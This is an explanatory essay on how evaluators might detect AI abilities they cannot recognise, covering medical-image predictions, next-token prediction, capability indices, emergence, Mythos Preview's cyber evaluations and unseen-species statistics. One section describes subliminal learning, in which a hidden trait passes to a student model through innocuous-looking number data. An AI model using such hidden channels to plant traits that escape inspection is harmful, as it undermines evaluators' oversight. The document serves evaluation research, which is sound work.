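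The researchers who studied eye images had more success than the X-ray researchers in finding where the information was. They made heat maps and showed them to ophthalmologists who did not know what each model was predicting. For predictions of sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, not which feature of that part mattered, so a doctor who studied the optic disc would still not know what to look for. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks than those behind the main results, which may have used different cues.

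The finding matters because retinal photographs, which doctors examine routinely, contained a strong signal of the patient's sex that doctors did not know about. Nobody needs the photographs to learn a patient's sex, which is easy to look up in their records.

### Predicting text better than people

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and their skill at this is one that human experts cannot recognise. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote less coherently than people do, but this does not mean that people predict text better.

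In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token in passages from the web. Sixty people played a game that revealed the correct token after each guess, and they were right 29% of the time over more than 18,000 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller, also scored higher than every player. Seven people played for roughly five hours each and did no better than average.

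Some of the models' lead over people at predicting the next token comes from the format, because models process text as tokens and people do not. The lead narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may also have won because they store more general knowledge than a person can. It adds that a model can predict well and still plan poorly.

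The models learn to assign a probability to every possible token rather than to guess just one, and training rewards them for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. The usual measure is perplexity, 2^*L*, where *L* is the average of −log₂ *p* and *p* is the probability given to the correct token (lower perplexity is better). A predictor that always split its probability evenly among eight tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 8.

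Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people a passage and two candidate tokens, and asked how likely each was to be the real next token. Let *h*(*x*) be a person's probability that token *x* comes next, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the ratio *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*), where *y* is the correct token. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so summing *r*(*x*, *y*) over every *x* gives 1/*h*(*y*), which reveals the probability the person gave to the correct token. The researchers used GPT-2 to pick a small sample of plausible alternatives and weighted the answers to represent the whole vocabulary.

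By this measure too, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are often bad at putting numbers on their confidence. But people also did worse in the simpler guessing game, which doesn't have these problems.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain why a language model that writes poorly can still predict text well. Writing coherently requires only one sensible continuation, while predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones, including details that readers don't notice. Someone who judged GPT-2 by reading its output would have missed its skill at prediction, which shows up in the probabilities it assigns and not in the quality of its prose. The skill was easy to measure, however, because the text supplies the right answer.

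### A preference hidden in numbers

Language models can also learn from patterns that people do not see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which the researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats. They had it produce unrelated output, such as continuations of number sequences, and then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on that output. Although the output never mentioned the trait, the student sometimes acquired it, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns.

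Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that anyone can download. Another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added parameters. That would make the effect less general than it first appeared. But OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so the paper concentrates on models that researchers can train themselves.

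Although a fondness for cats is barely an ability, the experiment matters for evaluation because developers sometimes judge what a model might have learned by examining its training data. Google's Bengali claim, for example, was discredited once someone checked the list of training languages. Someone who inspected the student's training data would have found only numbers. The trait was easy to detect by asking the finished model about animals, but an evaluator would have needed a reason to ask about them.

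### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

The limits of what experts can recognise may change. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. Its strength was easy to recognise because it won games, but the ideas behind its moves were harder to identify, since even a strong player might see no reason for a particular move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of these ideas by developing a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero's internal workings that did not appear to be part of human chess knowledge. They selected positions that illustrate each concept and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn from them. All four improved at solving such positions. They conclude that AlphaZero may hold chess knowledge that people do not yet have but can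 understand.

The students' improvement is encouraging because it suggests that evaluators can sometimes learn to recognise abilities they previously could not. But this is close to a best case, since chess has fixed rules and an undisputed way to check who is right, and the students were among the best players in the world. With only four students, it is difficult to say how much of the improvement would carry over to other players or to ordinary games.

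The method can't distinguish a concept too complex for any grandmaster to learn from one that is meaningless, because the players would fail to improve in either case. A study of this kind can therefore show that some of a system's knowledge is teachable, but not how much is unteachable.

### Does a more capable system escape its testers?

These cases bear on a general argument about AI systems that surpass the people testing them. It has three premises.

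1. To test for an ability, someone needs an idea of what the ability is.
2. The ideas that evaluators can have are limited by their own competence.
3. A system more capable than its evaluators has abilities beyond that limit.

If all three are true, evaluators will miss some abilities of any system that surpasses them, however hard they work.

The first premise is close to true but less demanding than it seems, because an evaluator only has to think of the result, not the method. Gichoya and colleagues had to think of the possibility that a model could predict race, but they did not need any idea of how it would do so, and they still don't know.

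The second premise is the argument's weakest point, because people can think of many tasks that they cannot do. For example, anyone can propose testing whether a system can predict next month's earthquakes, though no person can predict them. Radiologists on the X-ray team helped to test for an ability that they lacked. If "ideas" means ideas of tasks, people's competence does not set a firm limit on their ideas.

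Still, what experts can recognise has some influence on what gets tested. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, connects radiologists' inability to identify race from scans with people not having seriously considered that AI could do so before the study. Banerjee and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers had rarely looked for this ability because radiologists do not use race when they read scans. Experts tend to investigate what their profession treats as possible and useful. The X-ray team had a reason to look further because there was already a problem with differences in diagnosis between racial groups. They would not have had that reason if the ability had produced no visible side effects.

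The third premise is plausible, but "more capable" can mean several things. The X-ray models could do almost nothing except classify images, and GPT-Neo-125M was a weak model even in 2022. Neither was more capable than a person overall, yet each did something that people could not do or check by eye. A system can therefore have abilities that experts can't recognise without surpassing people in general. For the same reason, these examples do not show that such abilities become more common as systems improve.

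A more capable system can probably do more things that no evaluator has imagined. But evaluators also learn, as the grandmasters did, and they can use other AI systems to help, although AI judges become unreliable on hard tasks too. If a system's abilities tend to improve together, tests of familiar ones may also give some warning about the rest. The problem will grow if systems gain unfamiliar abilities faster than evaluators learn to recognise them, but none of the studies described here compares the two rates.

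Models may become easier to understand as they approach human level, because they use concepts that people share, and harder again once they pass it. Shlegeris and colleagues cite this suggestion from a 2019 post on the views of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. If that is right, experience with systems near human level would make later ones look easier to evaluate than they are. The post predates nearly all the models discussed here, and Shlegeris and colleagues add the complication that language models had already passed human level at the task they train on.

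### Testing by outcome

The X-ray study suggests a practical way to measure abilities that experts cannot recognise. Nobody on the team could see race in an X-ray, but the hospitals had recorded the race patients reported. The researchers measured the models' ability precisely by comparing their answers with those records. This kind of outcome test needs a checkable result but no expert judgement. Web text provided such results for next-token prediction, and won games provided them for AlphaZero.

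Outcome tests can go beyond expert opinion. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient experiences. Patients are the authority on their own pain, so scoring a model against their reports can show that it is right where a doctor reading the same image would have judged it wrong.

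This is a strong objection to the claim that evaluators can't measure abilities beyond their own, but a weaker one to the claim that such abilities will go unnoticed, because somebody still has to choose which outcome to test for. Hospitals had X-rays and information about race for years before anyone combined the two at this scale. Banerjee and colleagues report that they had to collect the race labels for the Stanford chest X-rays during the project. Three other large public collections that Yang and colleagues used, with about 278,000 images in total, contain no information on race, so a researcher with only those images could not have run the test.

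Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients from their study because hospitals recorded that category in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. Their results therefore don't show whether the models could identify those groups.

Some predictions are hard to check because the outcomes are slow or rare. Besides sex and age, Poplin and colleagues tried to predict which patients would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. They had to use patients photographed at least five years earlier, and only 631 of tens of thousands had such an event. Only 150 of those were in the test group. The AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74. The interval for sex, which was recorded for every patient, was much narrower, at 0.966 to 0.971. Evaluators would have far fewer cases for testing whether a system could give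 good advice about a war or a once-in-a-century flood.

An outcome test can also miss an ability because of how the ability was elicited or which data were used. Before the final version of the X-ray study appeared, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a network could predict race from chest X-rays at another institution, and got an AUC of only 0.66. They trained the network on other collections, then fine-tuned its final layers on their 1,296 X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this training procedure lowered the result. Both teams tested for the right outcome and had the labels, so the difference probably came from elicitation or the data.

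A successful outcome test shows that a system has an ability but not how the ability works. The X-ray models performed well across three American collections, but without knowing the cue, nobody can say with confidence whether they would do so in another country or with a new scanner. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers check their models' performance separately for each race, sex and age group, and that medical datasets include the information needed to do so. This would catch harmful differences in diagnosis even if the cue were never found, though not differences between groups that no one had thought to record.

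### Consistency checks

Some tasks have no outcome to check a system's answers against, or none that arrives in time to be useful. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a partial solution. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still know a rule that the answers to two related questions should follow. If a system's answers break that rule, at least one of them is wrong.

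"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether an AI's answers contradict each other in chess, forecasting and legal judgements. A chess program gave opposite assessments of two positions that were equivalent under the rules of the game. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would improve and then worsen over the years, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. An AI judge refused a defendant bail but granted it once the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history. The researchers could identify these errors without knowing the true value of the position, the future record or the correct bail decision.

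A consistency check can also show the minimum size of a program's error. If two chess positions must have the same true value but the program's scores for them differ by *d*, at least one score must be wrong by *d*/2 or more. An evaluator can calculate this without knowing the true value or being able to beat the program.

Consistency checks can miss errors that a system makes consistently. A program that rated every chess position as equal would pass a check that equivalent positions get the same rating, even though it had no ability to evaluate them. A system that applied the same false assumption everywhere could also pass. When a check does find an inconsistency, it shows that the system gave a wrong answer, but not whether the system would do better with another prompt or more time.

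Consistency checks therefore help people decide how far to trust a system on a task they have already given it. They are much less useful for discovering what else it can do, because an evaluator has to choose both the task and the rule its answers should follow. A researcher could have confirmed that the X-ray models gave the same diagnoses for mirrored or brightened copies of an image without seeing any sign that the models could also identify a patient's race.

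## Whether general measures of ability predict the untested ones

Evaluators can't test a model on every task it might be able to do, but they may not have to. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. If this pattern extends to tasks nobody has tried, evaluators could use a model's results on familiar tasks to infer roughly what it can do on the rest. Universities reason similarly when they admit students to study law based on their grades in history and mathematics.

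A general ability measure is one or a few scores that researchers compute from many benchmarks and use to predict performance on other tasks. To check such a measure, they hide some results and see how well they can predict them from the rest. The best-known measures do fairly well, but the checks differ in what they hide. Some hide the results of strong models, some hide individual scores, and some hide whole benchmarks. Only predicting a hidden benchmark is much like predicting performance on a task that nobody has tried.

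### Principal components

For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 publicly available language models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They summarised the scores using principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. If three models scored 20%, 40% and 60% on one benchmark and 30%, 50% and 70% on another, their points would lie on a straight line, and each model's position along that line would capture all the differences between them.

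In real benchmark scores, the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of scores on all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

To predict accuracy on a further task, they used an equation of this form:

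accuracy ≈ σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α)

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's positions on the three components. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The β values show how much each component matters for the task, and α adjusts for how hard the task is.

The researchers usually estimated these values from 47 weaker models and then predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for tasks on which performance had seemed to jump unpredictably as models grew, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In May 2024 they published their equations before new models came out, and the forecasts held up on 20 newer models they collected by September. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of much weaker models, though this test covered only the top tenth of models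 on each agent benchmark.

However, the researchers held out models rather than tasks. The values of β and α for the Persian questions came from weaker models' answers to the same questions, so someone had already posed the task to dozens of models. The researchers also predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help stronger models with mathematics, but they could do so only because they knew about the technique and could try it on weaker models. Nobody could have made that forecast when GPT-3 came out, because nobody knew about the technique yet.

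### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often take different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and old models score zero on new benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows this equation:

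score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_*b* controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and α_*b* is 2, it should score 88%.

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For cross-validation, they repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The mean squared error they report corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

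Ho and colleagues then compared the capability estimates with a measure from outside the index, the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. After the researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons, the capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the rest. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The estimates, which combine many benchmarks, therefore predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did.

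Forecasting a score with the index requires the benchmark's difficulty, which can only be estimated once some models have taken the test. Estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. An evaluator who relied on it could therefore expect models to keep failing a hard task for longer than they will, which is more dangerous than expecting them to succeed too soon.

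The index can also show that progress is speeding up. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but also gave false alarms in 38% of those where the rate stayed the same. A real alarm would give evaluators a reason to test more thoroughly, but wouldn't indicate which abilities to test.

### Predicting performance from what a task demands

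Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method that needs no earlier results on the task. They wrote 18 scales for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with examples for every level. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

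A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with low ability in logic should fail a question that demands a lot of logic, however good its other abilities are.

The researchers then trained a separate program for each model to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that the program gave a higher forecast to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. Fine-tuning a language model on the text of the questions needed much more computation. It did as well as the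 ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks.

An evaluator could use this method to screen thousands of written tasks without running them, then test the ones a model seemed likely to pass. An AUC of 0.75 is high enough to help set priorities but not to rule out an ability.

Forecast accuracy on hidden benchmarks also fell most for the reasoning models, which included the most capable models in the study. Their AUC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts get worse on unfamiliar material mainly because their training questions did not cover enough combinations of demands. There were also too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, more varied and harder questions would improve the forecasts, but people would have to keep writing them as models improved.

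### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Forecasts of this kind would be much less useful if abilities appeared without warning, as three-digit addition seemed to in GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of these problems, a version with 13 billion solved 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, solved 80%. They compare performance on a single task to a day's weather, which is harder to predict than the average for a season.

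In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent". By their definition, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models perform no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer's group replotted the results using measures that give credit for partial progress and found mostly smooth improvement.

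The way a task is scored can create a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changes the final score, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the score from 11% to 60%. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that a question becomes much harder when it combines ten simple additions and requires all of them to be correct, even though the sums themselves are unchanged.

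The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's jump look less abrupt. If an addition problem has a three-digit answer and errors in each digit are independent, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. This is still a large improvement, but a researcher who had counted correct digits would have seen clear progress in the 13-billion-parameter version.

Scoring does not seem to explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks. This measure can improve gradually, but it began to rise only after the models' average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also found abrupt changes on several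 continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some jumps might be real.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that some jumps may also be apparent because researchers often tested too few models. With only five models of very different sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden leap. When they plotted results from dozens of models, performance on several supposedly emergent tasks followed an S-shaped curve, and results from models only slightly better than chance were enough to predict when the rise would come.

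Smooth improvement on a task helps only people who are already measuring it, who can score individual steps, test more models and extrapolate. Successively larger versions of GPT-3 may have been gradually better at building web pages, but OpenAI apparently had not tried the task, so it had no curve to extend. The only curve that developers always have is the model's average error on text, which need not match progress on any particular task.

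The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. A plan that needs ten correct steps is useless to most people if the model usually gets only nine of them right. When its accuracy rises a little, the practical effect really is sudden, even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much warning general measures can give. Anthropic considered the model so good at cyberattacks that it did not release it publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

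The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level security challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The Institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the model would do against a well-protected network.

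Completed attempts rose from none to three in ten, which looks like a new ability. Progress looks steadier in the average number of completed steps, which rose from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes a similar argument by the blogger Scott Alexander. He pointed out that scores on Cybench, a security benchmark, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and that any continuous progress can look sudden on a badly chosen measure.

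Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation in the Institute's April report. Epoch AI notes that by June, the Institute had reported that the model could finish it in three of ten attempts. The two results may be for different versions, since Epoch says there was an early version of Mythos Preview as well as the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners. Either way, the first failure was a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do two months later. The Institute also found that scores kept rising as the model processed more text, up to the maximum it allowed, and expected more computing power to raise them further.

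People disagree about whether Mythos Preview's general ability was on trend. Anthropic computed its own version of Epoch's index, including benchmarks that aren't public. Zvi reports that earlier Claude models followed a clear line and Mythos Preview rose above it. The writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos Preview with other companies' models and found no acceleration overall. On his reading, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on the index and were now slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

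Zvi thinks the comparison with other companies' models is meaningful, but that earlier Claude models are a better baseline because Mythos Preview probably shares their weaknesses on the index. He still doesn't consider it a break in the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. The dispute is partly about which models to include in the trend line, and scores on the index can't show which choice is right.

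A narrower index showed a clearer jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two was hard to see at first because models were already scoring near the maximum on many of the available benchmarks, and it became clearer when harder ones appeared.

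Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch found much less evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in discovering weaknesses. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had paid to run them. If so, earlier models already had part of what people took for a new ability, but nobody had used it on this scale.

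Beren Millidge, who works on training AI models, suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview specifically on cyberattacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check success automatically, as it often can with a cyberattack. Millidge points out that the model improved enormously on security, substantially on programming and less in most other areas, which would be odd if the gains came mainly from a larger model. He calls his account highly speculative and has no inside information.

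If Millidge is right, a general measure would miss such a jump because the developer had raised one ability much faster than the rest. The developer would know what it had trained for, even if outside evaluators did not. Millidge also believes that similar training could bring existing open models to a similar level, probably within a year. If so, those models already have the capability, in the sense that feasible further training would bring it out, but their scores on a general index would not show it.

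Mythos Preview was better than expected at security tasks, an area that evaluators already tested. The AI Security Institute had tracked security skills since 2023 and had built a simulation that no earlier model could finish. Trends correctly suggested that models would get better at cyberattacks, but a forecast based on those trends could have put this level about seven months too late. If the ability had been one that nobody was measuring, there would have been no benchmarks to reveal the error.

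### Uneven abilities and doubtful benchmarks

A general measure can be accurate on average but badly wrong about one ability. Ho and colleagues found that their index underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis, which found a second component in the scores. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

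Zhou and colleagues also found that different abilities improve for different reasons. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people think. If developers train for different things, evaluators may most need to know about the abilities that a single overall score predicts worst.

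Researchers also disagree about what the common factor represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, borrows the concept of construct validity from psychology. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics benchmark might instead measure whether a model saw the questions in training, and its answer key may contain mistakes.

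Kearns argues that the main factor in many such analyses, including the one by Ruan and colleagues, is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most tasks, so scores on different tasks rise together even if the underlying abilities are distinct. His alternative method treats size as a cause of ability and allows for errors in the benchmarks. On a large set of public results, it predicted scores on hidden tasks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

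His argument weakens the case for extending the forecasts to unfamiliar tasks, though they can still be useful, since size can be a good predictor. If abilities rise together because they rest on a shared skill, a new task that needs this skill should follow the pattern. But the abilities may rise together only because developers have been making models larger. In that case, the pattern could weaken when developers improve models in other ways, such as training them intensively on one kind of task.

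Benchmark names can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable knowledge and other skills. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general capability. A high correlation between two benchmarks may therefore mean that both measure the same thing under different names, which would make predicting one from the other less impressive.

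Even if the measures predicted every hidden benchmark perfectly, that wouldn't show how well they predict abilities that no one has thought to turn into a task. People wrote all the hidden tasks, and chose them because they seemed useful, interesting or easy to score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks in Epoch's index probably over-represent mathematics and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions on understanding other people's minds, and few that required a model to act and adapt over time.

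These measures would probably have missed the ability to identify race from a chest X-ray, for example. Principal components and Epoch's index need results from models that have already tried the task. Zhou and colleagues' scales need only a written question, but they were designed for language models, and a rater would have had to judge how hard the question was. Before 2021, a rater who consulted radiologists would probably have concluded that no system could answer it.

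## Estimating how much remains unseen

General ability measures help predict how a model will do on a task someone has described, but they don't estimate how many abilities nobody has described yet. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have caught only some of them. They can estimate how many they missed from how often they caught the others. Researchers have begun to apply the same statistical methods to language models.

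### Why items seen once matter

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes how he then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. The answer was about 75. A formula that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956 gives this number by alternately adding and subtracting Corbet's counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, up to the species he caught fifteen times.

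The species Corbet caught only once are the most informative about how many he missed. He nearly missed these too, so he had probably missed other equally rare species by chance. If he had caught every species dozens of times, a new one would have been a surprise.

The simplest estimate of this kind is named after Good and Alan Turing. If *n* is the number of draws and *n*₁ is the number of items seen exactly once, the chance that the next draw will be something new is about *n*₁/*n*. This is because if we set aside one draw at random, its item is missing from the remaining draws only if it was seen exactly once, which is true of *n*₁ of the *n* draws.

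The same result follows from the probabilities. If an item has probability *p* of appearing on each draw, the chance of missing it *n* times and then drawing it is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. Its average contribution to *n*₁/*n* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). These differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for rare items. The totals over all items are therefore nearly equal, and we can show this without knowing how many items there are or how likely each one is.

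### A worked example

Suppose evaluators run 200 probes of a model, each revealing one ability, and find 110 distinct abilities. Of these, 60 appear once, 25 twice, 15 three times, 5 four times and 5 five times.

The Good–Turing estimate is 60/200, so the next probe has about a 0.30 chance of revealing a new ability. The Good–Toulmin formula estimates how many new abilities another 200 probes would reveal:

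*n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − *n*₄ + *n*₅ = 60 − 25 + 15 − 5 + 5 = 50

This is slightly below the 60 that a constant chance of 0.30 would produce, because each discovery leaves less to discover.

The alternating signs come from the chance of missing an ability in the first 200 probes and finding it in the next 200. If an ability appears λ times on average in 200 probes, this chance is e^−λ(1 − e^−λ), which expands to e^−λ(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, these terms are the chances of seeing the ability exactly once, twice and three times, so the counts *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ can stand in for them.

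Two hundred probes are not many for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate from *N* draws is wrong by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

For 200 probes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.36, so the guarantee is only that the true chance of the next probe revealing a new ability is below 0.66. With 10,000 probes, the margin falls to 0.05. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. But even if no ability had appeared exactly once in the 200 probes, the guarantee would still have allowed a chance of up to 0.36.

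The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate ability. Evaluators have no agreed way to decide whether translating Bengali and translating Hindi are one ability or two, whereas biologists mostly agree on how to separate butterfly species. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing estimate to items that language models produced, grouping them by how many words they shared. When items had to share many words to count as the same, nearly every item counted as new and the supply of new items looked unlimited. In the worked example, an evaluator who split abilities finely enough could raise the estimate from 0.30 to 1 without running another probe.

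### Looking further ahead

To look further ahead, let *t* be the number of future probes divided by the number of past ones. The Good–Toulmin formula becomes *n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …. The powers of *t* grow only when *t* exceeds 1, but then they grow quickly, and a few frequently seen abilities can dominate the result.

| Further probes | New abilities, plain formula | New abilities, smoothed formula |
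|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | not needed |
| 200 | 50 | not needed |
| 400 | 220 | 73 |
| 600 | 1,170 | 91 |

The plain formula predicts 1,170 new abilities from 600 probes, which is impossible because each probe reveals only one. In a projection this far ahead, each ability seen five times adds 243 to the estimate and each one seen four times subtracts 81, so seeing a single ability five times instead of four would raise the estimate by 324.

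Smoothing reduces the influence of these later terms. A version that Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted introduced in 1976 multiplies the *i*th term by the probability of getting at least *i* heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + *t*). The table uses *k* = 5, chosen by a rule from Orlitsky and colleagues.

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates can be reliable for values of *t* up to roughly the logarithm of *n*, and that no method can do much better for every possible distribution. Forecasting further ahead therefore requires far more testing. Increasing the number of probes from 200 to 200,000 extends the forecast, as a multiple of the testing already done, by a factor of only about 2.3.

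Short forecasts are more reliable. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) examined a setting in which one sample can contain several species, and the presence of one species may depend on another. The error of the Good–Toulmin estimate was still within a factor of two of the best possible error for forecasts that at most doubled the sample. This result is useful for language models because their responses often contain several related items.

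### How many theorems does a model know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used these statistics to estimate how much language models know but have not shown. They applied their five-step method, KnowSum, to mathematical theorems as follows.

1. Generation: they sent nine models the same prompt many times, asking for the names of 20 theorems each time and encouraging rare ones.
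2. Verification: they looked up each answer on Wikipedia, in a database of mathematical publications and on a website of proofs, and discarded any they couldn't find.
3. Clustering: they merged different names for the same theorem, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Counting: they recorded how many theorems had appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Extrapolation: they used the smoothed formula to estimate how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers, and added this to the number already seen.

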